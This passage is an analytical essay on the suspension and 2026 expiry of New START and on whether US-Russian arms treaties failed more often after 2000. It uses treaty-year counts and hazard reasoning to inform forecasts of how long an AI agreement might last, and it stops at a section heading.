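A less famous agreement, signed in 2000, obliged the United States and Russia each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Both planned to turn it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant ran far over budget, and the Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Putin complained that the United States could dig up and recover diluted plutonium, and the agreement did require Russian consent to a change of method. But when he suspended the agreement on 3 October 2016, his conditions for resuming it included the United States lifting its sanctions, paying compensation for them and reducing its forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000. Russia formally denounced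 the agreement in October 2025.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000, but on 2 November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. Russian officials said they were matching the American position and that Russia wouldn't test unless the United States did. Russia kept its monitoring stations running. It also remained a signatory, so it still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, a duty it renounced for START II in 2002.

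## How was New START suspended and allowed to expire?

After the INF Treaty ended in August 2019, New START was the only treaty still capping American and Russian nuclear weapons. Neither country withdrew from it, and it stayed in force until 5 February 2026, the last day its text allowed. By then, though, neither side had inspected the other's missile bases for more than five years.

### What New START required

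Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague in April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. It set three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed long-range warheads
- 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not

Liang and Kimball (2026) explain in *New START on the Brink* that the third limit was meant to prevent a sudden breakout. Without it, a country could have kept a large stock of empty launchers and filled them quickly. The warhead limit was about 30 percent below the 2,200 that the Moscow Treaty had allowed, but it was less strict than it looks, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *The Aftermath* that the United States has up to 800 weapons available for its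 bombers.

The treaty's system for checking compliance was unusually thorough. The two countries exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, showed each other new types of missile and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, had to meet at least twice a year to deal with disputes. Before 2020 the two sides carried out eighteen inspections a year, according to *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations. The negotiators had specified the inspectors' equipment in detail, including "two rolls of adhesive tape".

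New START was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile at short notice. Satellite images can show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Without inspections, the limits on deployed missiles and bombers (700) and on all launchers and bombers (800) were much easier to check than the limit on deployed warheads (1,550).

Both countries met all three limits by 5 February 2018. The treaty's first term was due to end on 5 February 2021, and Article XIV allowed one extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration hesitated to use it and tried to bring China into three-way talks instead. Late in 2020 it offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a warhead freeze, but Russia refused. Biden took office in January 2021 with about two weeks left, and on 3 February he and Putin agreed to extend the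 treaty for the full five years.

That was the only extension the treaty allowed, so from February 2021 its latest possible end date was known. Forecasters still had to judge whether the treaty would last until then and whether anything would follow it.

### From paused inspections to suspension

In 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them, and Russia refused, as NTI's *The End of New START* recounts. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was supporting Ukraine's defence. The State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty from 2022 onward because of the missing inspections and meetings.

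Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and formal notice followed on 28 February. He said Russia would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks. Neither condition concerned American conduct under the treaty. He later said Russia would keep to the numerical limits.

The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful". New START, like the CFE Treaty, has no clause on suspension. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and the flight measurements that missiles transmit during tests. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russia from inspecting American bases.

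In late March 2023, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing all information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). This seemed to reverse the foreign ministry's promise a month earlier to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. However, the promise seems to have held, because CFR reported in February 2026 that the two countries still shared launch notifications.

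In June 2023 the Biden administration said it was ready to discuss, without preconditions, what should follow New START (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Russia wasn't interested, and Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov objected that year to "compartmentalization", the long-standing American practice of negotiating about nuclear weapons separately from other disputes.

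After Russia suspended the treaty, the State Department had to assess Russia's compliance with the limits without inspections. It found no large-scale breach, but stated in three annual reports in a row that the United States could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit. In the January 2025 report, it also assessed that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it "by a small number" for part of the year.

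The Federation of American Scientists points out that the evidence for the suspected excess comes from satellites and other intelligence, and nobody outside the US government can check it. Any excess would have been militarily trivial, but the uncertainty shows how the loss of inspections weakened the treaty. In 2019 an American inspector could have counted the warheads on a Russian missile, but by 2024 the United States could say only that Russia was "probably" near the warhead limit.

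### The offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer included no verification. Since the treaty couldn't be extended again, this would have been a political promise with no legal force, like the informal observance of SALT I's limits after 1977.

Trump said in October that the offer "sounds like a good idea", but no negotiations followed. In January, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) reported Moscow's complaint that it no longer had a clear contact in Washington for discussing the offer. On 8 January, *The New York Times* published an interview in which Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. He wanted the new agreement to include China and thought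 President Xi would be willing.

Chatham House reasonably argued that accepting Russia's offer of a year of limits without verification would have kept some predictability and allowed time for talks. Russia had roughly kept to the limits since 2023, so this promise was more credible than its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles.

Some American experts saw no use in limits that nobody could verify. Others thought the limits were out of date. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official whom CFR interviewed, favoured a modest increase in deployed warheads because the United States had a growing number of Chinese targets to cover. The US Defense Department puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads and expects it to reach 1,000 by 2030. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, replied that Russia and China would increase their forces too, leaving the United States with the same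 problem.

The signals conflicted in the treaty's last days. On 3 February 2026, Ryabkov said Russia needed "far-reaching shifts" in American policy toward it before it would discuss strategic stability (a nuclear balance in which neither side is tempted to strike first). On 5 February, the day the treaty expired, Axios reported that negotiators had talked overnight and that the two countries might keep observing the limits, though neither president had approved this. China's foreign ministry said the same day that China would not join disarmament talks for the time being, because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

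Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms control podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. If that deal existed, the talks it was meant to allow achieved little. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, quoted a source who said that no dialogue was taking place and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

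Each government blames the other for the lapse. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, attributes it to an American wish to be free to deploy warheads from its reserve. Some American experts did want this, but Gatilov leaves out the three years in which Russia refused inspections, which had made it hard to win support in Washington for a promise without verification. American accounts have to explain why the US gave no formal answer before the deadline to an offer that President Trump had called a good idea. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, writes that Trump turned the offer down and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

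### Have the two countries stayed under the old limits?

As far as is publicly known, neither country has exceeded New START's limits, but the evidence is thin. Each side knows less about the other's forces than it did in 2019, and outsiders know less than either side.

Estimates of how fast each side could add warheads give some idea of what may have happened since February. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically put 400 to 500 more warheads on its submarine missiles, but this would take many months because each submarine has to return to port. It could also increase the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800, but this would be slower and would compete for staff and money with a modernisation programme that is already late. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its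 submarines.

Loading bombers is the quickest way for either country to build up, because crews could do it within days or weeks. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so this wouldn't breach the old limit of 1,550 warheads. Adding a small number of warheads to Russian missiles might breach it, because Russia was already so close to the limit in 2024.

To comply with New START, the US Navy had closed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen them after 1 March 2026. In *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, Howard (2026), a serving naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes per submarine in October. This suggests that the navy hadn't reopened the other four, though she may have been describing the fleet as the treaty left it.

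The two countries may well still be within New START's limits at the end of 2026. But that could be because increases take time and money, so it wouldn't prove that they are restraining themselves.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Through the spring and summer, Russian officials said the United States was interested in talks, but they didn't report any taking place. Ryabkov said in June that Moscow had noticed "signals" that Washington might discuss some aspects of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone, but that a full dialogue would require a change in American policy toward Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In May, Putin and Xi had jointly condemned Trump's plan for ground- and space-based missile interceptors as a threat to stability, as Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reported. New START did not address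 missile defence beyond a line in its preamble, and Russia is unlikely to accept that again.

In September Trump raised the idea of three-way talks with Xi. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov answered that US–Russian talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Peskov also pointed out that China had never considered its participation necessary. In October he said that the United States and Russia had to take the British and French arsenals into account, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026).

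The governments' positions conflicted. Washington wanted China included, Beijing declined, and Moscow wanted Britain and France taken into account and a better relationship with Washington. On 11 November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, formally regretted that nobody had accepted Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits, as Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported.

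Eight days later Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda, apparently because Trump insisted. Their joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. The fourth affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention limits on anyone's forces.

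Kimball calls this useful but far from sufficient. In 2022, the same three countries, along with Britain and France, had affirmed the same sentence about nuclear war and said they looked forward to a world without nuclear weapons. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. Still, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had discussed the subject together, and Trump spoke there of exploring reductions, which he called "a very hard thing to do".

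The Russian government lowered expectations within a day. On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, whether bilateral or three-way, though he said the summit might move the sides closer to studying the subject in more depth. He also said it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapon were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Putin's foreign policy aide, Yuri Ushakov, was a little more positive on 25 November, saying that the three foreign ministries would continue work on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, as Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reported. In early December there were still no negotiations in any format, by Kimball's account.

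### Did New START fail?

A forecaster who includes New START in a table of treaties can defensibly record its outcome in at least three ways. The table contains so few treaties that the choice noticeably changes the failure rate.

The simplest reading is that New START completed its term. The treaty limited both countries' forces for ten years, with an option to extend for five more, and the limits were in force for all fifteen. Either government could have withdrawn early. Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties but not New START, and Putin suspended inspections while the United States was arming Ukraine against him, but said he would keep to the limits. It would be strange to call the treaty a failure because it ended on the date both governments had agreed to. If a five-year AI agreement ended after five years with both sides inside its limits, most people would say it had worked.

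This reading leaves out the inspections, data and regular meetings that New START also required, all of which Russia stopped providing. CFR notes that some critics called what remained a "zombie" treaty. In their view, it failed in February 2023, after twelve years, and its expiry was a formality. As with CFE, the suspension date is arguably more informative than the date the treaty legally ended. The case for using the suspension date is even stronger when forecasting agreements on things that are hard to see from outside, where a limit without inspections may be worth very little.

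New START was badly damaged after 2023, but it still partly worked. Chatham House makes the best case against the zombie view. Both sides still said they were keeping to the numerical limits, there was no evidence of a large breach, and the expectation of compliance continued to influence what they did. The Federation of American Scientists adds that both had planned their modernisation programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. When Russia suspended the CFE treaty, by contrast, it stopped treating that treaty's limits as binding.

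On the third reading, the treaty ran its full term and the failure was that nothing replaced it. The two governments were at least negotiating a successor when SALT I and START I expired, but they were not doing so when New START expired in 2026.

Long-range nuclear forces also went without a treaty cap for seventeen years between SALT I and START I. The Federation of American Scientists overlooks this gap when it writes that no treaty caps such forces for the first time since 1972. Chatham House more accurately describes the present as the first time since the early 1970s that legal limits are absent and no other agreement is under negotiation.

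The failure to replace New START was a failure of diplomacy, and it shouldn't count against the durability of agreements if the forecast is about whether states will keep a promise until its end date. But many people who ask how long an AI agreement would last want to know whether limits will still exist in, say, twenty years. For limits to last that long, a fixed-term agreement has to survive its term and then be renewed or replaced. New START survived most of its term but was not renewed or replaced when it expired.

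New START probably needs a split entry in the table, because its verification ended through suspension in February 2023 and its limits expired without replacement in February 2026. If the table has room for only one outcome, New START would count as a failure to replace in 2026 under the rule used for the earlier expiries, which was whether the limits continued in some agreed form. That judgment could become less harsh if the two governments turn out to have stayed under 1,550 warheads by some private understanding, or if the dialogue promised in Shenzhen leads to a new treaty within a year or two. Hardly anyone now counts START I as a failure, although its successor came into force fourteen months after it expired.

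## Did treaties fail at a higher rate after 2000?

By a simple count, treaties did fail at a higher rate after 2000. Neither Washington nor Moscow formally withdrew from an arms treaty with the other before then. Since 2000, one or the other has withdrawn from four, a rate of about 2.6 percent a year. But four is a very small number, and a gap this wide would appear fairly often even if the underlying risk of withdrawal had never changed.

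### Ten treaties, 225 treaty-years

The count covers ten treaties that were in force between the two powers at some point after 1972. Each treaty is counted from the day it came into force until either power withdrew, it expired or a new treaty replaced it. Treaties still in force are counted up to 5 December 2026. An exit is the first formal withdrawal by either power, dated to the day it took effect. SORT is the official abbreviation for the 2002 Moscow Treaty.

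| Treaty | Counted from | Counted to | Why it left the count | Years before 2000 | Years since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 3 Oct 1972 | 3 Oct 1977 | Expired | 5.0 | 0 |
| ABM | 3 Oct 1972 | 13 June 2002 | US exit | 27.2 | 2.4 |
| INF | 1 June 1988 | 2 Aug 2019 | US exit | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| TTBT | 11 Dec 1990 | 5 Dec 2026 | Still in force | 9.1 | 26.9 |
| PNET | 11 Dec 1990 | 5 Dec 2026 | Still in force | 9.1 | 26.9 |
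| CFE | Nov 1992 | 7 Nov 2023 | Russian exit | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| START I | 5 Dec 1994 | 5 Dec 2009 | Expired | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Open Skies | 1 Jan 2002 | 22 Nov 2020 | US exit | 0 | 18.9 |
| SORT | 1 June 2003 | 5 Feb 2011 | Replaced | 0 | 7.7 |
| New START | 5 Feb 2011 | 5 Feb 2026 | Expired | 0 | 15.0 |
| **Total** | | | **4 exits** | **about 74** | **about 151** |

There were no exits in 74 treaty-years before 2000 and four in 151 afterwards. The Congressional Research Service gives only the year CFE started, but an error of a few months would barely change the total number of treaty-years.

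The four treaties that expired or were replaced are censored, like treaties still in force, so their years are included without counting their endings as exits.

### Could the difference be chance?

If the risk of exit per treaty-year had been the same before and after 2000, each exit would have had a 67 percent chance of falling after 2000, because 151 of the 225 treaty-years do. The chance of all four exits falling after 2000 would then be 0.67⁴, or about one in five. That is far above the one-in-twenty threshold researchers usually use, so the four exits don't establish that treaties failed at a higher rate after 2000.

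This result doesn't show that the hazard stayed the same, though. All four exits came after 2000, which is the most lopsided result that four exits can produce. Even if the hazard had risen tenfold in 2000, the test could not have given a probability below one in five. With the same treaty-years, getting below one in twenty would take eight exits, all after 2000. Only nine of these treaties were in force at any time after 2000, so almost all of them would have had to end by withdrawal.

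All four exits came after 2000. This would happen about 55 percent of the time if the hazard tripled in 2000, 20 percent of the time if it didn't change, and about 6 percent of the time if it halved. The record is therefore a little less than three times as likely under a tripling as under no change. That should make a forecaster somewhat more inclined to believe in an era effect, but someone who began with strong doubts should still have them.

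The rates are just as uncertain. With four exits in 151 treaty-years, the exact 95 percent interval for the true hazard is 0.7 to 6.8 percent a year. The absence of exits before 2000 doesn't rule out a hazard of 4 or 5 percent in that period either, so the hazard could have been higher before 2000 than after, though that isn't the most likely reading.

### Is 2000 the right place for the break?

The case for a break in 2000 gets weaker when the years are split more finely.

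| Period | Exits | Treaty-years | Exits per 100 treaty-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1972 to 1989 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 1990s | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2000s | 1 | 67 | 1.5 |
| 2010s | 1 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 2020 to Dec 2026 | 2 | 25 | 8.1 |

The 2000s and 2010s look more like the 1990s than like the years since 2020. At the rate of the 2000s, a period with 50 treaty-years would have no exits nearly half the time, so chance could explain why the 1990s had none. The counts also depend on arbitrary decade boundaries. If the INF Treaty had lasted five months longer, the 2010s would have had no exits and the 2020s would have had three.

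The year 2000 is a round number that falls shortly before the first exit. Any cutoff placed just before the first failure puts all the failures after it, and the one-in-five figure is not adjusted for this. A fairer test would use a date that someone had a reason to choose before looking at the exits.

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 is the obvious break date to test, since many people who want to discount old cases mean those from the Cold War. Another is 2014. The Congressional Research Service notes that some have seen Russia's treaty violations, together with its annexation of Crimea and invasion of Ukraine that year, as the start of its rejection of the whole set of security agreements. The next table shows results for both dates, for 2000, and for the date that best fits the data. The last column gives the chance that at least as many of the four exits would fall after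 the break as actually did, if the hazard had never changed.

| Break on 1 January | Exits and treaty-years before | Exits and treaty-years after | Chance with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0 in 30 | 4 in 195 | 57% |
| 2000 | 0 in 74 | 4 in 151 | 20% |
| 2014 | 1 in 165 | 3 in 60 | 6% |
| 2019 | 1 in 195 | 3 in 30 | 0.9% |

The timing of treaty exits gives essentially no support for a change in the exit rate at the end of the Cold War. Only 30 treaty-years fall before that point, and a constant exit rate would produce no exits in them more than half the time. The evidence for a change in 2014 is stronger but still only suggestive.

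With a break in 2019, the hazard rises from 0.5 to about 10 percent a year, but there is little reason to choose that year without knowing that the INF Treaty ended in it. A search for the best-fitting break has four sensible places to put it, one just before each exit. A rough correction for that search multiplies by four the chance of seeing such a large rise if the hazard had been constant, bringing it to about 3.5 percent. The evidence that exits bunched at the end of the period is still stronger than the evidence that anything changed in 2000, and it would be fairly good if the exits were independent of one another.

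### One administration, two exits

The INF and Open Skies exits were not independent, because the first Trump administration decided on both. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration thought arms control restricted American flexibility too much and limited other countries too little. A government that holds this view and has already left one treaty is more likely than usual to leave another, so a forecaster learns much less from the second exit than from the first.

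Most of the late cluster's apparent strength comes from counting one administration twice, because the calculations above treat the INF and Open Skies exits as separate draws. If they count as one decision, only three decisions remain, and the chance that all of them fall after 2000 rises from 20 to 30 percent. For a 2019 break, the chance rises from 0.9 to about 5 percent, and to roughly 15 percent after correcting for the choice of date.

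Counting presidents instead of treaties avoids part of this problem. Ten presidents have held office since the first two treaties came into force in October 1972. None of the first six withdrew from a treaty in the table, though Reagan gave up the SALT II limits in 1986. George W. Bush and Trump, both among the last four, did withdraw. If the two who withdrew were scattered at random among the ten, both would be among the last four about 13 percent of the time. This is similar to the result from the treaty count, and it rests on even fewer events.

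It also leaves out Russia, where counting leaders hardly helps. Putin has been president for all but four years since 2000, and he decided to suspend CFE in 2007 and New START in 2023, and to leave CFE later that year. Russian behaviour in this period largely reflects one man's choices, so it can't show how often a different Russian leader would have made them.

One treaty's survival can also depend on another's. Neither party may leave PNET while the TTBT is in force, so PNET's 27 treaty-years since 2000 reflect no decision separate from the decision to stay in the TTBT. Since New START expired, these two treaties are the only ones in the table still in force. Each further year will add two treaty-years to the count but only one independent chance of an exit, so waiting for more data of this kind will do little to settle the question.

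### The treaties that failed were also old

When the United States or Russia withdrew, the ABM Treaty was 29 years old, INF and CFE were 31, and Open Skies was almost 19. Before 2000, only the ABM Treaty had reached its eighteenth year in force, so the earlier period had very few treaties as old as those that later failed.

It is hard to tell from the record whether treaties tend to end after two or three decades or whether politics turned against them after 2000. Treaties younger than 18 years account for 151 of the 225 treaty-years, 65 before 2000 and 86 after, and no party quit one in either period. Older treaties account for about 9 treaty-years before 2000, with no exits, and 65 after, with four. If only age mattered, and the hazard was zero up to 18 years and constant from then on, all four exits would still have fallen after 2000 about 59 percent of the time.

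The age pattern is partly an artefact. Anyone looking for an age that separates the exits from the other treaties would naturally choose 18 years, and several treaties had fixed terms too short for them to grow old. The pattern also depends on counting only formal withdrawals, since Russia suspended CFE when the treaty was 15 years old and New START when it was 12. So the record doesn't show that young treaties are safe, but it leaves open how much of the rise after 2000 is due to the period and how much to the age of the treaties.

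### How much depends on the definition of failure?

Formal withdrawals are the easiest endings to assign a date to, but other measures of failure are also defensible, so the table below repeats the count under other rules. The last column again gives the chance that at least this many of the failures would fall after 2000 if the hazard had never changed.

| Rule | Failures before 2000 | Failures since | Rate since 2000 | Chance with a constant hazard |
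|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal exits only | 0 in 74 | 4 in 151 | 2.6% | 20% |
| Suspensions also count | 0 in 74 | 5 in 132 | 3.8% | 11% |
| New START's expiry also counts | 0 in 74 | 5 in 151 | 3.3% | 14% |
| Expiries of New START and SALT I also count | 1 in 74 | 5 in 151 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Informal limits before 2000 also count | 1 in 98 | 4 in 151 | 2.6% | 35% |
| Testing treaties dropped | 0 in 56 | 4 in 97 | 4.1% | 16% |
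| Three hotline-type agreements added | 0 in 150 | 4 in 232 | 1.7% | 14% |
| Suspensions count and testing treaties dropped | 0 in 56 | 5 in 78 | 6.4% | 7% |

Treaties failed at a higher rate after 2000 than before under every rule, but the chance of seeing such a difference if the underlying rate had not changed is never below one in twenty. The estimate of the later rate depends heavily on the rule. A treaty has an 84 percent chance of lasting ten years at a failure rate of 1.7 percent a year, and a 53 percent chance at 6.4 percent.

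Counting suspensions as failures raises the rate by nearly half. It adds New START to the failures and dates CFE's failure to its suspension in December 2007 instead of Russia's formal exit. The earlier date removes the sixteen treaty-years in between.

How expiries affect the comparison depends on how one treats SALT I and New START, which expired nearly fifty years apart. Both governments kept observing SALT I's limits after it expired in 1977. Russia offered to do the same with New START's limits, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, rejected continuing to abide by the treaty the day after it expired. The Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension would have to be formal, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quoted an American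 official as saying of the reported handshake deal on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement".

That difference justifies calling New START's expiry a failure and SALT I's a continuation. But a forecaster who asks only whether a new treaty replaced the old one would have to count both as failures, because SALT II never came into force. Counting SALT I's expiry in 1977 as a failure raises the chance in the last column from 14 to 36 percent. Including the informal limits that the two sides observed before 2000, and counting Reagan's abandonment of them in 1986 as a failure, has a similar effect. The contrast between a Cold War without failures and a recent period with many depends heavily on leaving such cases out.

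The testing treaties, by contrast, lower the post-2000 failure rate. They supply 54 of the 151 treaty-years since 2000, more than a third, but are easy to forget. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, for instance, states that no nuclear arms control treaties remain between the two countries. Arguably, they should be excluded because they have restricted little. The United States has observed a moratorium on all nuclear tests since 1992, so the 150-kiloton ceiling has not constrained it since then, and neither party has carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion since PNET came into force, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty*.

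The argument against dropping treaties because they were easy to keep is that the forecaster will be left with a sample of treaties that failed. The easy treaties may also soon face more strain. Both governments threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). But an underground test of less than 150 kilotons wouldn't breach the TTBT, so the treaty could survive a return to testing and keep adding years without failure to the count.

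Adding the hotline, Incidents at Sea and launch notification agreements lowers the rate, as expected, but also slightly sharpens the contrast between the periods. Nearly half of these agreements' treaty-years fall before 2000, compared with a third for the ten treaties, so they add relatively more to the period without exits. A forecaster could therefore strengthen the apparent evidence for an era effect by adding agreements that nobody has ever tried to leave, which is a good reason not to put much weight on small differences in the last column.

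### How young treaties come to look fragile

The treaty-year method is slightly laborious, but the simpler method of sorting agreements into long-lived and short-lived can go wrong, as it did in Budlong's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021).

Budlong, then a master's student at the University of Denver, studied which design features help an agreement last. She drew her cases from a dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives the dates they were signed and came into force. Kreps built the dataset to study how agreements come to take effect, not how they end. Of its 48 agreements, 29 had come into force. Budlong coded each for four features: a body for settling disputes, a verification system, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a provision for transferring technology. She called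 an agreement "long" if it had lasted more than 24 years and "short" otherwise, a threshold she took from the spread of durations in her data.

Budlong's study classed seven agreements as short. They include the Treaty of Bangkok, which makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 arrangement for intercepting shipments of dangerous weapons. All seven began in 1997 or later, and Budlong finished her study in November 2021, so none of them could have lasted more than 24 years by then. The Treaty of Bangkok had been in force for 24 years and would have been classed as long after one more.

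This is censoring, and here it determined the whole outcome. Budlong acknowledges that without these cases there would have been no variation left to explain. In practice, agreements were labelled "long" if they began before 1997 and "short" if they began later. A reader who took the labels at face value would conclude that newer agreements are much less durable than older ones. Forecasters are trying to detect that kind of change, but here it resulted only from when the agreements began.

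A second distortion comes from how Budlong treated replaced treaties. He counted a treaty as still in force if a later agreement absorbed or followed it. Under that rule, SALT I, which ran for five years, and START I, which ran for fifteen, both counted as long treaties. SORT was listed as still in force in 2021, ten years after New START had replaced it, but was classified as short because it had begun too recently. The ABM and INF treaties were correctly classified as long, but that label doesn't show that the United States withdrew from both. Budlong also listed a set of test ban negotiations as "in force" since 1997, although no comprehensive test ban has ever taken effect.

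These problems bear on Budlong's most striking result, that agreements without verification tended to last longer. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification, including two voluntary groups of countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. If the outcome measure really reflects when an agreement started, the result may show only what kinds of agreement states made before 1997. Budlong says she can't show cause and effect. She also distinguishes how long an agreement lasts from whether it works, and cites Andrew Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, which found that agreements without verification run a substantial risk of non-compliance.

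Budlong suggests that later researchers use a hazard model, which handles both distortions in the count of ten treaties. The Treaty of Bangkok would enter the model with 24 treaty-years and no exit by 2021, which is mild evidence of durability rather than evidence against it.

Four exits are too few for even a hazard model to improve the estimate much. Uppsala University's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a much larger collection, first released in June 2024 and extended a year later, that covers arms control agreements since 1817. A count based on it could include many more endings and several more changes of era. But most of those endings would involve other governments and other weapons, so a forecaster would be replacing a sample that is too small with one that is less like the case at hand.

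## What caused the collapse, and would the same causes act on other agreements?

Forecasters should discount the older cases if something changed after the Cold War that makes any agreement between rivals more likely to fail, but they have much less reason to if the change concerned only the United States and Russia. The causes were mixed. American politics has become more hostile to arms limits, which would affect any agreement the United States joined, and countries outside the old bilateral agreements have become more powerful. Cheating and new technology threaten many kinds of agreement, but they already did in the 1970s. The dispute over NATO and Ukraine is mostly specific to the governments involved.

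A forecaster can't tell from the dates of the exits whether the period was to blame at all, a problem more basic than how to weigh these causes.

### Age, era and cohort

Any of three effects could have produced the exits after 2000. An age effect makes a treaty more likely to end as it gets older, for example because its text goes out of date. An era effect raises the risk for treaties of every age at once, as a collapse in relations might. A cohort effect makes treaties from a certain period less durable throughout their lives, because of the conditions in which governments wrote them.

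A treaty's age is the current year minus the year it began, so anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third. Suppose that a treaty's hazard grows by 5 percent with each year of age and that nothing else matters. The same hazards, for every treaty in every year, would result if age had no effect, the hazard grew by 5 percent with each calendar year, and each later starting year made a treaty about 5 percent safer. In symbols, let the logarithm of the hazard be a constant plus

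α × age + β × year + γ × starting year.

Adding any number to α (age) and γ (starting year) and subtracting it from β (year) doesn't change the model's predictions, because a treaty's age always equals the year minus its starting year. More treaties wouldn't solve this. A large data set could still reveal a sudden jump in one year for treaties of all ages, but ten treaties are too few to show one clearly.

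The ABM Treaty was in force for just under 30 years and the INF Treaty for just over 31. A crude rule that treaties last about thirty years would have predicted that they would end in 2002 and 2018, which is right to within about a year. The claim that treaties became fragile after 2000 also fits both endings, but it doesn't explain why the INF Treaty ended seventeen years after the ABM Treaty. The thirty-year rule even fits Open Skies if its age is counted from signature, since that treaty took almost ten years to come into force.

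| Treaty | Signed | First exit took effect | Years from signature to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | May 1972 | June 2002 | 30 |
| INF | Dec 1987 | Aug 2019 | 32 |
| CFE | Nov 1990 | Nov 2023 | 33 |
| Open Skies | Mar 1992 | Nov 2020 | 29 |

The exits are spread over 21 years, yet the treaties' ages at exit differ by only about four. This pattern depends almost entirely on the ABM Treaty. Governments signed the other three treaties within a five-year period and began leaving them within another, so their ages at exit would be similar whatever the cause. The two testing treaties, signed in 1974 and 1976, are still in force after fifty years. The suspensions also favour an effect of era over one of age, since Russia suspended CFE 17 years after signing it and New START less than 13 years after.

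The collapse is also consistent with a cohort effect. All four treaties date from between 1972 and 1992, were written for the Cold War or its immediate aftermath, and had no end date. SALT I, START I and New START had end dates and legally remained in force until then.

These accounts imply different forecasts for a new agreement. If the risk of collapse depends only on a treaty's age, the agreement should be fairly safe for its first decade or two, as young treaties were in both periods. If the risk depends on the era, the agreement is at risk from its first year, and at the post-2000 exit rate of 2.6 percent a year it has a 77 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the collapse came from a flaw in how governments wrote the treaties of 1972 to 1992, the outlook depends on whether negotiators repeat that flaw.

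Researchers can avoid the problem by replacing the calendar year with whatever they think changed, such as the state of relations, the party in power or the number of countries with the weapon. Because there are only four exits, they would have to do this by reading the cases closely.

### Which causes fit which endings?

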